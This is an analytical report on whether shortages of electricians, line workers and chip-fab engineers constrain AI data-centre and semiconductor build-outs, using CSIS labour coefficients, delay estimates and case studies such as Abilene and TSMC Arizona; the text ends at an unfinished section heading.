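The result also depends heavily on how many people finish training. If only 60% did, the original intake would produce 16,800 new electricians a year, fewer than the 20,000 who leave, and the trade would shrink. The doubled intake would produce 33,600, so the trade would grow by 13,600 a year instead of 36,000.

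The example also shows why figures for job openings can mislead as a measure of shortage. Job openings are positions to be filled over a period, including replacements for leavers. At the old intake, the trade has 28,000 openings a year, of which 20,000 are replacements, and it fills all of them.

### Retirement waves

Retirement waves result from hiring booms decades earlier. If a trade takes on unusually many young people over a few years and few in the years that follow, the large group reaches retirement age at about the same time. If exits in the example double to 40,000 a year while 28,000 people qualify, the number of journeymen falls by 12,000 a year. If employers double their intake of apprentices only when the wave arrives, the number falls by 48,000 over the four years before the first larger class qualifies, although the extra apprentices do some of the lost work in the meantime.

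A trade can have a high share of older workers without facing a wave of retirements. BlackRock says nearly a fifth of construction workers are over 55, which would be about 160,000 people in a trade of 800,000. If they retired evenly over ten years, 16,000 would leave each year, which the 20,000 exits in the example already cover. If they all retired within five years, an average of 32,000 would leave each year, which is more than the example covers.

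Employers can predict a wave of retirements because they know how old their workers are. It causes a shortage only if they fail to train replacements in time. Retirements matter to an AI forecast mainly if they will be higher over the next few years than they were in the years on which the forecast is based.

### Faster ways to find labour

New trainees are a small part of any large trade, so a modest change in how existing workers spend their time can matter more than a change in the number of trainees. Blank and Stigler point out that new entrants added less than 5% to the engineering profession each year, and that even a slight improvement in how firms used their engineers could offset a considerable shortfall in graduates.

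Overtime is the quickest way to get more work from the same people. If all 800,000 electricians worked 44 hours a week instead of 40, with no drop in hourly output, the gain would equal 80,000 extra workers. By comparison, doubling the apprentice intake would add 14,000 workers in the first year. But tired workers make mistakes, and some crews already work long weeks.

Employers can also pay people to travel, or bid them away from other kinds of work. Both help the data centre without adding anyone to the national workforce. American research laboratories grew this way after the Korean War. Folk says that most of the roughly 350,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1963 were either newly trained or had come from other duties.

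Later retirement adds labour, but each year of delay gives only a one-time increase. If 10,000 electricians who would have retired this year stay until next year, the country has 10,000 more electricians at work than it otherwise would. That gain lasts only if those due to retire next year also stay on.

Immigration can add skilled workers quickly where the law allows it. Since the United States expanded its temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers have been able to bring in engineers in about a year, which is less time than any degree takes. These visas mainly serve graduates and do much less to supply construction workers. Electricians also need licences, and many American states issue their own, so an experienced electrician may need new paperwork or another exam before taking a job in another state. If states recognise one another's licences, electricians can move to where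 the shortage is worst.

Firms can also reorganise the work. American companies once had newly hired engineers spend a year or two on elementary drafting, but largely stopped when engineers became expensive. The National Research Council notes that technicians can take over some of a scientist's tasks, perhaps after extra training. It also warns that employers who hire less qualified people may get slower development, more errors and more need for supervision.

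### Four weeks or four years of training?

Narrower training is the most disputed of these shortcuts. Meta backs a four-week course for data-centre workers, while the building unions defend the four-year apprenticeship. The two prepare people for different jobs. A journeyman electrician can read plans, find faults, work safely near live equipment and move from a data centre to a hospital. A month is too short to learn all that, but much of the work on a large site consists of the same few tasks repeated thousands of times.

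The benefit of the short course depends on how many of those tasks journeymen can hand over. CSIS's estimate implies about 900 electrician-years of work for a one-gigawatt site. Suppose, for illustration, that people with four weeks' training could do 30% of it. The site would then need 630 electrician-years from journeymen, and the same number of journeymen could build about 43% more capacity. The actual gain would be lower because journeymen would have to check the trainees' work, and licensing rules may forbid unlicensed workers from doing some of it.

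Meta gains from a short course, which supplies workers sooner and probably more cheaply, while union members gain from a long apprenticeship, which limits the number of people competing with them. Barnow and colleagues found that several occupations in which workers were already hard to find had raised their entry requirements or might do so. Pharmacy, for example, had begun to require a doctorate. Barnow and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons for such changes, but say the extra cost of qualifying could make a tight market worse.

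For a forecast of the next two years, the short course looks better because a new apprentice can't qualify in that time. Over ten years the apprenticeship is better, since it produces people who can work wherever they are needed and later train others. A country that put most of its recruits through four-week courses could run out of journeymen to supervise them.

### Why supervisors and instructors are the slowest to grow

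If an apprenticeship takes four years and a good site supervisor needs another five years of experience, someone who starts an apprenticeship in 2026 will be ready to supervise in 2035. Almost everyone who can supervise a data-centre project before 2030 is therefore already in the trade.

Rapid growth immediately raises the demand for people who can train apprentices. At the old intake in the example, there are 112,000 apprentices and 800,000 journeymen, or about one apprentice for every seven journeymen. By year four of the doubled intake, there are 224,000 apprentices and 824,000 journeymen, or more than one for every four. The number of classroom instructors also has to double, but the best candidates can often earn more on a building site. If they become instructors, building sites lose some of their most experienced workers when the sites are busiest.

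Folk reports that during the engineer shortage of the 1950s, American colleges found it hard to raise the pay of engineering and physics professors without raising everyone else's, and were left with persistent vacancies. Universities could use graduate students to fill some of the gaps. An electrical contractor has fewer such options, because a second-year apprentice can't safely supervise a first-year one.

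### Two historical surges

During the Second World War, employment in American shipyards grew from under 200,000 in mid-1940 to about 1.7 million at the end of 1943, nearly doubling every year. Most of the new workers had never built a ship. The yards made this possible by building the same simple cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, over and over, welding large sections together before lifting them into place, and training people for single tasks. The first Liberty ships took about eight months each, and within two years the average was under two months.

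The shipyards show that a workforce can grow far faster than its apprenticeships would suggest, if employers can divide skilled jobs into simple ones. Data-centre builders can copy some of this approach, since the largest companies also repeat their designs. But the wartime yards had advantages that AI companies lack. The government paid for the ships, directed scarce materials to the yards and held back civilian production that would have competed for workers. The country still had millions of unemployed people in 1940. Shipbuilders also brought their workers to a limited number of giant yards, while data-centre crews have to move to a new site when they finish one.

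The Trans-Alaska Pipeline is closer to today's build-out, because private companies paid for it and competed for workers in an open market. They built it between 1974 and 1977 and employed about 28,000 people at the peak in 1975. Even in the spring of 1977, Alaska had only about 155,000 wage and salary jobs outside farming. The peak workforce was therefore equivalent to about the same share of Alaska's jobs as the share of American skilled tradespeople that OpenAI says its plans will require.

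Carrington (1996), in *The Alaskan Labor Market during the Pipeline Era*, finds that wages in the state were very flexible and that labour supply responded strongly. More people came to work, and each worked longer hours. This supports the view that money can solve a local shortage quickly, as it has in Abilene.

The Alaska pipeline is much weaker evidence about a national shortage than about a local one. Alaska could recruit from the rest of the United States, where 28,000 workers were a tiny fraction of the labour force. If data centres in Texas, Louisiana and Ohio all need electricians at the same time, they can't all recruit them from elsewhere in the country. The pipeline job was also temporary and expected in advance. People may put up with long shifts far from home for two or three years of high pay, but an AI build-out that lasts a decade would need many of them to stay for good.

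## Are there enough tradespeople to build data centres, and have shortages delayed them?

Building data centres in the United States takes a small share of the country's electricians, but a single site can need more electricians than live in the surrounding area. Local employers can therefore face a severe shortage even when the national figures look manageable. Many sites have opened late, but a lack of workers is only one of several reasons, and companies seldom say how much of a delay it caused.

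### From megawatts to workers

CSIS estimates labour needs by multiplying the capacity to be built by the work each megawatt requires. It measures that work in person-years (one person working full-time for a year). A megawatt of data centre capacity takes 5 person-years, a megawatt of power generation 6, and a megawatt of transmission 0.05. CSIS then divides the totals among ten groups of crafts, such as electricians, pipefitters and equipment operators, using government data on who works on similar projects.

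Electricians account for about 1,800 hours per megawatt, or 0.9 of the 5 person-years. A traditional office building might need 200–400 hours per megawatt. AI data centres need more because a rack of AI servers draws 40–50 kilowatts, compared with 5–10 in a conventional data centre, and depends on several layers of backup power.

CSIS runs its model for three scenarios named after earlier booms. In the low case, investment peaks in 2025 as it did in the dot-com boom, and the country needs about 63,000 skilled workers beyond normal growth by 2030. In the middle case, AI follows the path of the personal computer, investment rises until 2028, and the country needs more than 100,000. In the high case, AI becomes as important as electricity, investment continues through 2030, and the country needs more than 140,000. CSIS calls these sensitivity tests, not predictions. The low case is already out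 of date, because developers started twice as much capacity in the past 12 months as in the previous 12, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026).

The high case assumes 50 GW of new generating capacity by 2030. If developers build the same amount of data-centre capacity, the work comes to:

data centres: 50,000 MW × 5 = 250,000 person-years

generation: 50,000 MW × 6 = 300,000 person-years

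transmission: 50,000 MW × 0.05 = 2,500 person-years

That averages about 110,000 workers at a time over five years. CSIS's own figure is higher, perhaps because a build-out that speeds up needs more workers than the average in its last years.

Data centres alone would need 45,000 electrician-years of work, or 9,000 electricians a year. That is about 1.1% of the little over 800,000 electricians the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts in the United States. CSIS argues that moving existing workers around can't meet the total demand for skilled trades. Judging by its own figures, though, it seems this could supply enough electricians for data centres, since only about one in 90 would have to change projects.

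But 50 GW now looks too low. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that American developers will add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030, out of 300 GW announced. At CSIS's rate of 900 electrician-years per gigawatt, the demand would be:

| Build-out | GW a year | Electricians needed at a time | Share of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS high case, 50 GW in five years | 10 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
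| Rystad Energy forecast, 121 GW in four years | 30 | 27,000 | 3.4% |
| Everything announced, 300 GW in four years | 75 | 67,500 | 8.4% |

The current pace of construction is close to the middle row. Cleanview counts 58 GW under construction in November 2026. If this capacity takes two years to build, the work needs about 26,000 electricians at any one time.

The figure of 0.9 electrician-years per megawatt is uncertain. It implies that electricians do 18% of the labour on a data centre, while their union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), says electrical work makes up 45–70% of construction costs. The union's figure probably overstates the need for workers, because an electrical contractor's bill also covers equipment and cable, and the union benefits when electricians seem indispensable. But the 18% share may be too low, because CSIS took its mix of occupations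 from data on general building contractors, which often hire other firms to do the wiring. If electricians did half of all the work, Rystad Energy's forecast would require about 76,000 of them, or more than 9% of the trade.

OpenAI's claim that its plans require 20% of the skilled trades over five years is also ambiguous. It could mean that the work over all five years adds up to 20% of one year's workforce, an average of 4% a year, which is high for a single company but not absurd. It could also mean that the company needs a fifth of all tradespeople at any one time, which would be far more than CSIS's coefficients imply for the entire industry.

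### Why 81,000 openings are not 81,000 missing electricians

CSIS cites a government forecast of 81,000 openings for electricians each year from 2024 to 2034. About 7,000 of these come from growth in the trade, which is forecast to be 9% over the decade. The other 74,000 or so arise because electricians retire or change occupation, and employers fill openings like these every year. The 81,000 figure is therefore not the size of a shortage, though some people read it that way.

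Only about 20,000 of the electricians who leave the occupation each year retire, based on figures in Fore (2026), *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat*. More than 50,000 leave for other reasons. Some become supervisors or contractors and stay in the industry. But if better pay kept one in five of these people working as electricians, the country would gain over 10,000 electricians in a year, more than data centres would need in CSIS's high case.

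Fore also cites projections that AI will require more than 300,000 new electricians over the next decade. At CSIS's rate, 300,000 electricians could build about 333 GW of data centres every year, more than developers have announced for all of 2027–2030, so the projections probably include other kinds of electrical work or replacements for retirees. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimates that construction must attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026, but that figure covers every kind of building.

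CSIS says in one passage that nearly a fifth of construction workers are 55 or older, and in another that 25% are over 55. If these shares hold for electricians and the older ones retire evenly over ten years, the lower share gives the 16,000 retirements a year calculated earlier, and the higher share gives 20,000. The difference of 4,000 a year is nearly half of what data centres would need in CSIS's high case. The higher estimate is closer to the 20,000 retirements Fore reports.

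The National Electrical Contractors Association says applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from roughly 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than there were places. CSIS thinks a lack of instructors may be the tightest limit on training. An electrician with data-centre experience may earn $80,000–120,000 in the field, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000–70,000.

### One town at a time

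According to CSIS's coefficients, a 1.2 GW site like the one in Abilene takes 6,000 person-years to build, including 1,080 by electricians. The total is plausible because the more than 5,000 people at Abilene would do that much work in about 14 months, and a real project takes longer because its crew is smaller at the beginning and end.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Texas has about 71,000 electricians, so the site needs 1.5% of the work they do in a year. But the Abilene area has only around 180,000 people. If it had as many electricians per resident as the rest of Texas, it would have about 400. A site built over two years needs an average of 540, and more at the peak, so it would have to bring in electricians from elsewhere even if every local one worked on it.

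Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm in Abilene, has lost five workers to the data centre. He pays $20 an hour, while the data centre pays $35 plus overtime and a living allowance. Wristen now hires teenagers straight from high school, and says their mistakes in the first four or five months waste time and money. Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences.

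Demand for electricians will continue after the first Stargate buildings open. According to Powerstack, a power-industry newsletter, OpenAI and Oracle decided not to expand the site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW because of disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. But in October 2026 the developer Crusoe began constructing a 450 MW building there for Microsoft, and the work would take another 405 electrician-years.

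A region that builds data centres continuously can enlarge its own workforce. In the Washington area, which includes the data-centre hub of northern Virginia, the local branch of the IBEW has doubled since 2018 to more than 14,700 members, and its journeymen earn about $59.50 an hour. Building a local workforce is harder in a town with one giant site, where an apprentice may finish training after the construction jobs have gone. Elsewhere, Microsoft employs electricians who commute up to 75 miles or move temporarily. Its president, Brad Smith, calls the shortage of electrical workers the main problem slowing the company's expansion in the United States.

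On-site power could make the local problem worse. Rystad Energy finds that about half of the data-centre capacity planned in Texas will be at sites that generate at least some of their own electricity. If a 1.2 GW data centre also built 1.2 GW of generation, the generation would require another 7,200 person-years of work by CSIS's coefficients, more than the data centre itself. Small gas engines or fuel cells assembled in factories might take less work than the power plants on which this coefficient is based, but crews would still have to install them in the same town.

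### What employers pay and report

In 2026 the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) surveyed construction firms together with the National Center for Construction Education and Research (NCCER). Of the firms that answered, 58% said data centres increased competition for workers, and nearly half felt pressure to raise pay. Scripps News reports that only 36% said their openings had become harder to fill. Many firms therefore notice the competition but can still hire. AGC represents contractors and NCCER develops training courses, so both benefit from public concern about a shortage. The survey also includes firms that lose workers to data centres, and their difficulties are poor evidence that data centres themselves are late.

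Skillit, a company that matches tradespeople with contractors, finds that data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction jobs. Skillit makes its money from contractors who have trouble hiring, which gives it a reason to emphasise shortages. The premium also partly compensates workers for long shifts and time away from home, so it overstates how scarce they are. TechRadar reports that technicians who operate finished data centres earn 12% more than workers in the closest comparable occupation. This smaller premium suggests that the shortage is worse in construction.

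Construction costs show a similar pattern. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) finds that building costs rose by over 7% in a year in markets such as Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, compared with 3.9% nationally. It also cites reports that workers with specialised skills can double their pay by moving to data centres. Oxford Economics sells forecasts to the construction industry, but these local increases are what one would expect if crews were scarce near the hubs and easier to find elsewhere. However, the difference is only about three percentage points, and it includes materials and other local costs.

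In a Deloitte survey, 63% of data-centre executives named a shortage of skilled labour as their main obstacle to securing talent. This widely used figure comes from a ranking of recruitment problems, so it doesn't mean that 63% considered labour a bigger obstacle than power or permits.

### Power crews

In CSIS's model, even the high case requires only 2,500 person-years of transmission work over five years, or 500 workers at a time, which a forecaster could easily ignore. Yet 59% of American utility employers had difficulty hiring line workers in 2024, according to a federal energy-jobs report cited by EnergyNow (2026). If a region has only a few crews qualified to work on high-voltage lines, a shortage of several dozen people could delay connections for more than one large site.

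Grid work is also hard to staff quickly. Goldman Sachs expects the United States to need another 300,000 jobs by 2030 to make, build and run power equipment. It considers transmission harder to staff than building renewable power plants, because transmission work takes more training. Power companies also have to replace retirees, since nearly 30% of unionised electricians are between 50 and 70, while data centres recruit from many of the same trades.

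### China and Europe

Chinese developers have some advantages in staffing data centre construction. According to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), they have long used prefabricated sections, which reduce the skilled work on site and are new to American AI data centres. China's property slump has also left many construction workers looking for other jobs, while American data centres compete with homebuilders and power companies for workers. Former housing crews can't replace high-voltage electricians, so China may still be short of specialists. American companies already use Chinese labour indirectly by buying transformers and other electrical equipment made in China.

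Developers can wait seven to ten years for a grid connection in Europe's main data-centre hubs, according to IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026). A wait that long gives them ample time to find electricians for the building. But the grid itself also depends on labour, and Goldman Sachs estimates that Europe's power sector will need about 250,000 more workers by 2030.

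The pressure on builders is probably greater in the United States. UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* (2026) describes a report by the construction management company Turner & Townsend, which found that costs rose more than twice as fast in the US as worldwide. Only slightly more than a quarter of the industry professionals it surveyed thought their contractors had enough capacity for the work already waiting.

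### How many sites are late?

In December 2025, people familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025) attributes the delays largely to shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied delays at any site it needed to meet its contracts, and later told Fortune that its projects were "on schedule and on plan". Both accounts could be true if Oracle originally planned to finish some sites earlier than its contracts required. A move from 2027 to 2028 could mean a delay of a few weeks or more than a year, and nobody has said publicly how much of it was due to labour.

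SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, estimated in April 2026 that almost 40% of American data-centre projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. It looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compares them with typical construction times. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes a planned 1.4 GW campus of ten buildings in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The campus was due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed development on only one plot. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic.

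Oracle and OpenAI said the site was on schedule, but construction executives reported that OpenAI's sites lacked electricians and pipefitters. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that others also named permits, local opposition, power and equipment as obstacles. SynMax found that 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction. Some of these could still finish on time, because an 18-month project begun in June 2026 would be finished in December 2027.

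Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects, estimated that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW across about 140 projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that only 5 GW was under construction, with no sign of building work on the other 11 GW. Since building typically takes 12–18 months, much of that 11 GW had little chance of opening on time.

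*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the estimate in July, attributing it to Currence, the same company under a new name. The 5 GW and 11 GW figures are unchanged, so the July version is not a second estimate or an update on what happened during the spring.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, of the research company SemiAnalysis, object that such counts include projects that were never likely to open in 2026. For example, the developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no progress. APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus for early 2026 while still looking for a development partner and a customer. Delays to projects like these don't leave trained crews or finished buildings idle.

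SemiAnalysis also thinks Sightline missed a lot of real construction. In SemiAnalysis's data, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months for sites large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent. This means delays were not much worse than SemiAnalysis expected. Sites may still have opened later than their owners announced, because the forecast already allowed for delays SemiAnalysis considered likely. Both firms sell data on this market, so each gains if customers distrust its competitors.

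Late openings were also common before the current boom. According to Goldman Sachs, about 72% of data centres due within the next four quarters have historically opened on time, so about 28% did not. Latitude Media (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects Sightline expected in 2025 were late, which is close to the historical rate. SynMax's 40% is 12 percentage points above the historical rate. These comparisons are rough because the three figures come from different lists of sites, but a forecaster who blamed all late sites on new shortages would count many ordinary delays.

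### How 2026 has turned out

US data-centre capacity as a whole has not fallen short of what forecasters expected for 2026. In October, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the end of the year by 5 GW to 64 GW, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026). By November, Cleanview counted 65 GW in operation. Globally, large AI sites grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to International Energy Agency figures in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

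These totals can hide delays at individual sites, because other sites may have opened early or been missing from the lists of planned projects. The outlook for the next few years is also worse. Goldman Sachs cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 GW to 90 GW, which still implies 26 GW of growth in one year. Rystad Energy finds that slow construction is pushing nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–2028 past its planned year, much more than government pauses on permits are delaying.

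Developers have mostly kept starting new projects. They started 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 5 GW a year earlier. Starts fell to 8.4 GW in the third quarter, then reached 4.6 GW in October alone. Starts would probably not have recovered so quickly if a shortage of crews had been preventing them. Developers could still run short of workers later, when the buildings need wiring and cooling.

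Cleanview's figures also allow a rough estimate of build times. Developers started about 57 GW in the past two years (38 GW in the past 12 months and about 19 GW in the 12 months before), and 58 GW is under construction now. If projects finish in roughly the order they start, the average building takes about two years. This is at the upper end of Goldman's typical range of 18–24 months and 6–12 months above Sightline's range. The gap from Sightline's range would include delays from all causes, not just worker shortages, as well as the extra time needed for larger buildings.

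Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to record when construction starts at individual American sites, when each site first uses power and when it reaches 1 GW. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, but they belong to some of the richest developers, who can outbid others for electricians.

The method is also weakest during the stage when electricians do much of their work. Satellite images show a finished roof but not the wiring under it. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. If the equipment has arrived but there are too few electricians to connect it, its estimate could be too early until the company or a permit provides a better date.

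### How much of the delay comes from labour?

The best-documented delays have mixed causes. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site to the AI cloud company Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11. Late deliveries from suppliers accounted for two months of the delay. The other four or five came from installing and testing the electrical and cooling systems, which took far longer than building the shell. Cooling equipment was still being installed on the roof in December. A shortage of electricians or pipefitters could have caused some of that delay, but so could an unrealistic schedule from a developer with no previous American data centres.

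The data-centre company Core Scientific missed its target at Denton, Texas, because of permits, design changes for new Nvidia chips, bad weather and construction problems. Oracle's Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site without an approved gas pipeline, faces a much longer delay. In June 2026 Oracle still expected to deliver it in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

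Labour is named as a cause of the disputed Oracle delay for OpenAI, but not in any of these other cases. Labour shortages probably matter more than this suggests, because analysts can find rejected permits in public records, while a contractor that is 50 electricians short has little reason to tell anyone, especially when late delivery could cost it money.

Goldman Sachs calls supply-chain and labour shortages the most common causes of delay. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports Goldman's warning that the power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. These claims can both be true if labour causes many delays of a few weeks or months, while power causes fewer but much longer ones. For example, if ten sites each lose two months to labour shortages and two sites each lose two years waiting for grid power, labour delays five times as many sites but accounts for only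 20 of the 68 months lost.

Some delays occur before most construction workers are needed. GlobalData, a research company, finds that projects that broke ground between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 did so just over two years after they were announced, up from about 18 months for those that started between 2020 and mid-2025. A shortage of electricians to wire the buildings is unlikely to explain much of the increase, though a shortage of line crews or power engineers might.

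Long waits for power also give builders time to find workers. In Turner & Townsend's survey, 56% of respondents named access to electricity as a significant obstacle. More than half said a utility connection typically takes one to two years, and nearly a third said it takes longer. Waiting for equipment can have the same effect. Suppliers quote waits of three to five years for one small part of large transformers, and a site can't use its finished wiring until its transformer arrives.

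Shortages of tradespeople have probably delayed some large American sites by a few months and many sites not at all. This is a judgement, because none of these sources separates delays caused by labour shortages from other delays. It is consistent with the two-year build times in Cleanview's data and with the national capacity total, neither of which leaves much room for a long delay at the average site.

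Labour could become a bigger constraint in 2027, when much of the wiring will take place for the 38 GW of projects that developers started in the past 12 months. At CSIS's rate, those projects need about 34,000 electrician-years, twice as much as the projects started in the previous 12 months. Developers that install their own generators to avoid waiting for the grid also have less time to find a crew.

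## Does chip production depend on too few engineers in too few places?

A new chip plant depends on people who have set one up before, and most of them live in East Asia. American plants have struggled to find them, which has made it harder to produce chips in the United States. There is much less evidence that a lack of engineers caused the worldwide shortage of memory and advanced chips in 2026.

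### From building site to working chips

A chip plant, or fab, first needs builders to construct a clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the silicon wafers that become chips. Installers then bring in the machines and connect them to power, gases, chemicals and cooling. Electricians and pipefitters do much of this work, as they do in data centres, but fabs have far stricter standards.

Process engineers then raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by repeatedly tracing the causes of faults and adjusting the machines. If a plant makes 10,000 chips a day, raising its yield from 60% to 80% increases its output of working chips by a third, from 6,000 to 8,000 a day, without new machines. Technicians keep the machines running from then on.

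*Chipping Away* (2023), a study by Oxford Economics for the Semiconductor Industry Association, reports that nearly 80% of technicians qualify in six months to two years, while engineers typically study for four to ten years. *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), by the staffing firm AMTEC, reports that engineers then need 18 to 36 months of experience on the job to become fully productive. On those figures, an engineer who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would be fully productive between early 2032 and mid-2033.

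Colleges can't teach much of this in advance, because each chipmaker keeps its process secret and many faults appear only when a plant runs at high volume. TSMC starts its newest processes only in Taiwan. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, says in The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026) that researchers and plant staff have to work closely until a process is stable enough to move abroad.

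Short courses can bring in recruits. Community colleges around Phoenix awarded 589 certificates in the first year of a ten-day course for future technicians, and 149 workers at a nearby fab applied to teach it. But Oxford Economics doesn't expect the course to replace longer training for most technician jobs.

### Where the experienced people are

TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, mainly in Taiwan. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory that AI chips use. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the other machines and chemicals. The United States leads in chip design, but its share of world fabrication capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities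 Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

The supply of future engineers in these countries is shrinking. Taiwan recorded about 305,000 births in 2000 but only about 167,000 in 2010, so the number of people turning 24, about when many engineers finish a master's degree, will fall by about 45% between 2024 and 2034. The equivalent fall is about 27% in South Korea and roughly 10% in Japan and the Netherlands. Chipmakers can recruit abroad or hire a larger share of graduates, but their workforces will probably grow older. Each year's graduates are a small part of the workforce, so the decline matters more to forecasts for the 2030s than to those for 2028.

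SEMI, a chip-industry association, projects that by 2030 Europe will be short more than 100,000 engineers and the Asia-Pacific region more than 200,000 workers. It also says the industry will need a million more skilled workers worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* describes the million both as people to hire and as a possible shortfall. The first reading is more plausible, because the regional shortfalls total less than 400,000 even with the 67,000 that Oxford Economics projects for the United States.

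### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and hoped to start production in late 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025, blaming a lack of workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip plant (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). TSMC sent experienced people from Taiwan to help, more than 500 of them according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Quartz's *TSMC blamed a lack of skilled US workers for delays*.

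The Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, which represented many of the workers on the site, opposed the plan. Union leaders denied that American workers had caused the delay and accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. Each side had an interest in its account of the delay, since TSMC wanted visas and the unions wanted the work. Under an agreement reached in December 2023, TSMC would support a training programme, and the council accepted that some specialists might come from abroad.

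The plant then began mass production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). That is close to the original target, so the one-year delay TSMC announced in 2023 mostly did not happen. The installers from Taiwan may have recovered the lost time, or TSMC's announcement may have been too cautious. Companies also have some freedom to decide when early output counts as mass production.

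The Arizona plant took about three and a half years from the start of construction. The Korea Herald's *Why Korean memory giants aren't rushing to expand DRAM supply* gives roughly three years as the usual time for a fab, so Arizona was perhaps six months slower. Some analysts attribute part of the gap between American and Taiwanese building times to a lack of experienced builders. The plant earned a profit of $514 million in 2025, and Huang says its yields are "as good as" those of the flagship fab in Taiwan.

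Several American fabs have slipped, and the Congressional Research Service has collected the reasons that companies, officials and the press gave:

| Fab | Original start | Revised start | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 (began in late 2024) | Too few skilled installers |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, later moved up to 2027 | Uncertain subsidies; then AI demand for the earlier date |
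| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow subsidies |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Labour and supply shortages; environmental review |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak customer demand |

Labour is given as an explanation in two of the five cases. In Micron's case, the county government gave that explanation, while the company said only that it had based its new date on construction times elsewhere. TSMC was able to bring production at its second fab forward by a year when customers wanted more chips, which suggests that labour was not the binding constraint there.

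Labour could become a tighter limit as TSMC's Arizona site grows. The company has raised its planned investment there to $265 billion, for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it plans to move machines into the third fab in September 2027. The first two fabs were supposed to create 4,500 jobs. *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a projection of more than 21,000 permanent jobs for the wider build-out. Huang calls the number of available construction workers a physical constraint, and TSMC still has trouble getting visas for overseas hires.

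### A plant that lost its specialists

A battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building near Savannah, Georgia, suddenly lost visiting specialists on 4 September 2025, when immigration agents detained 475 people there, including 317 South Koreans. The South Koreans had entered on short-term business visas or without visas under a waiver programme. They were installing machinery and training American workers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hyundai battery plant in Georgia reportedly set to open* (2026).

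The plant was due to open in late 2025 but was not ready until April 2026. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, had predicted a delay of two to three months. *한인 300명 구금 사태 나왔던 현대차-LG엔솔 배터리 공장, 이달 가동 준비* (도, 2026) reports that he later said most of the detained workers had returned with visas to help finish the job. Semafor's *Hyundai-LG opening battery plant after US ICE raid causes monthslong delays* (2026) quotes him as saying the plant was "launching on time", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier schedule.

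Most of the 500 or more people now employed at the plant are local. The factory therefore needed the Koreans mainly for its start-up, much as TSMC needed its installers from Taiwan. The raid is an imperfect measure of the Koreans' value, because it also stopped construction and frightened other workers. A battery plant is also easier to start than a leading-edge fab, where losing the specialists could cause a longer delay. A year after the raid, the two governments had still not settled on a special visa for short-term technical work, according to Kang (2026), in *South Korea US visa*.

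### Are 67,000 American chip jobs going unfilled?

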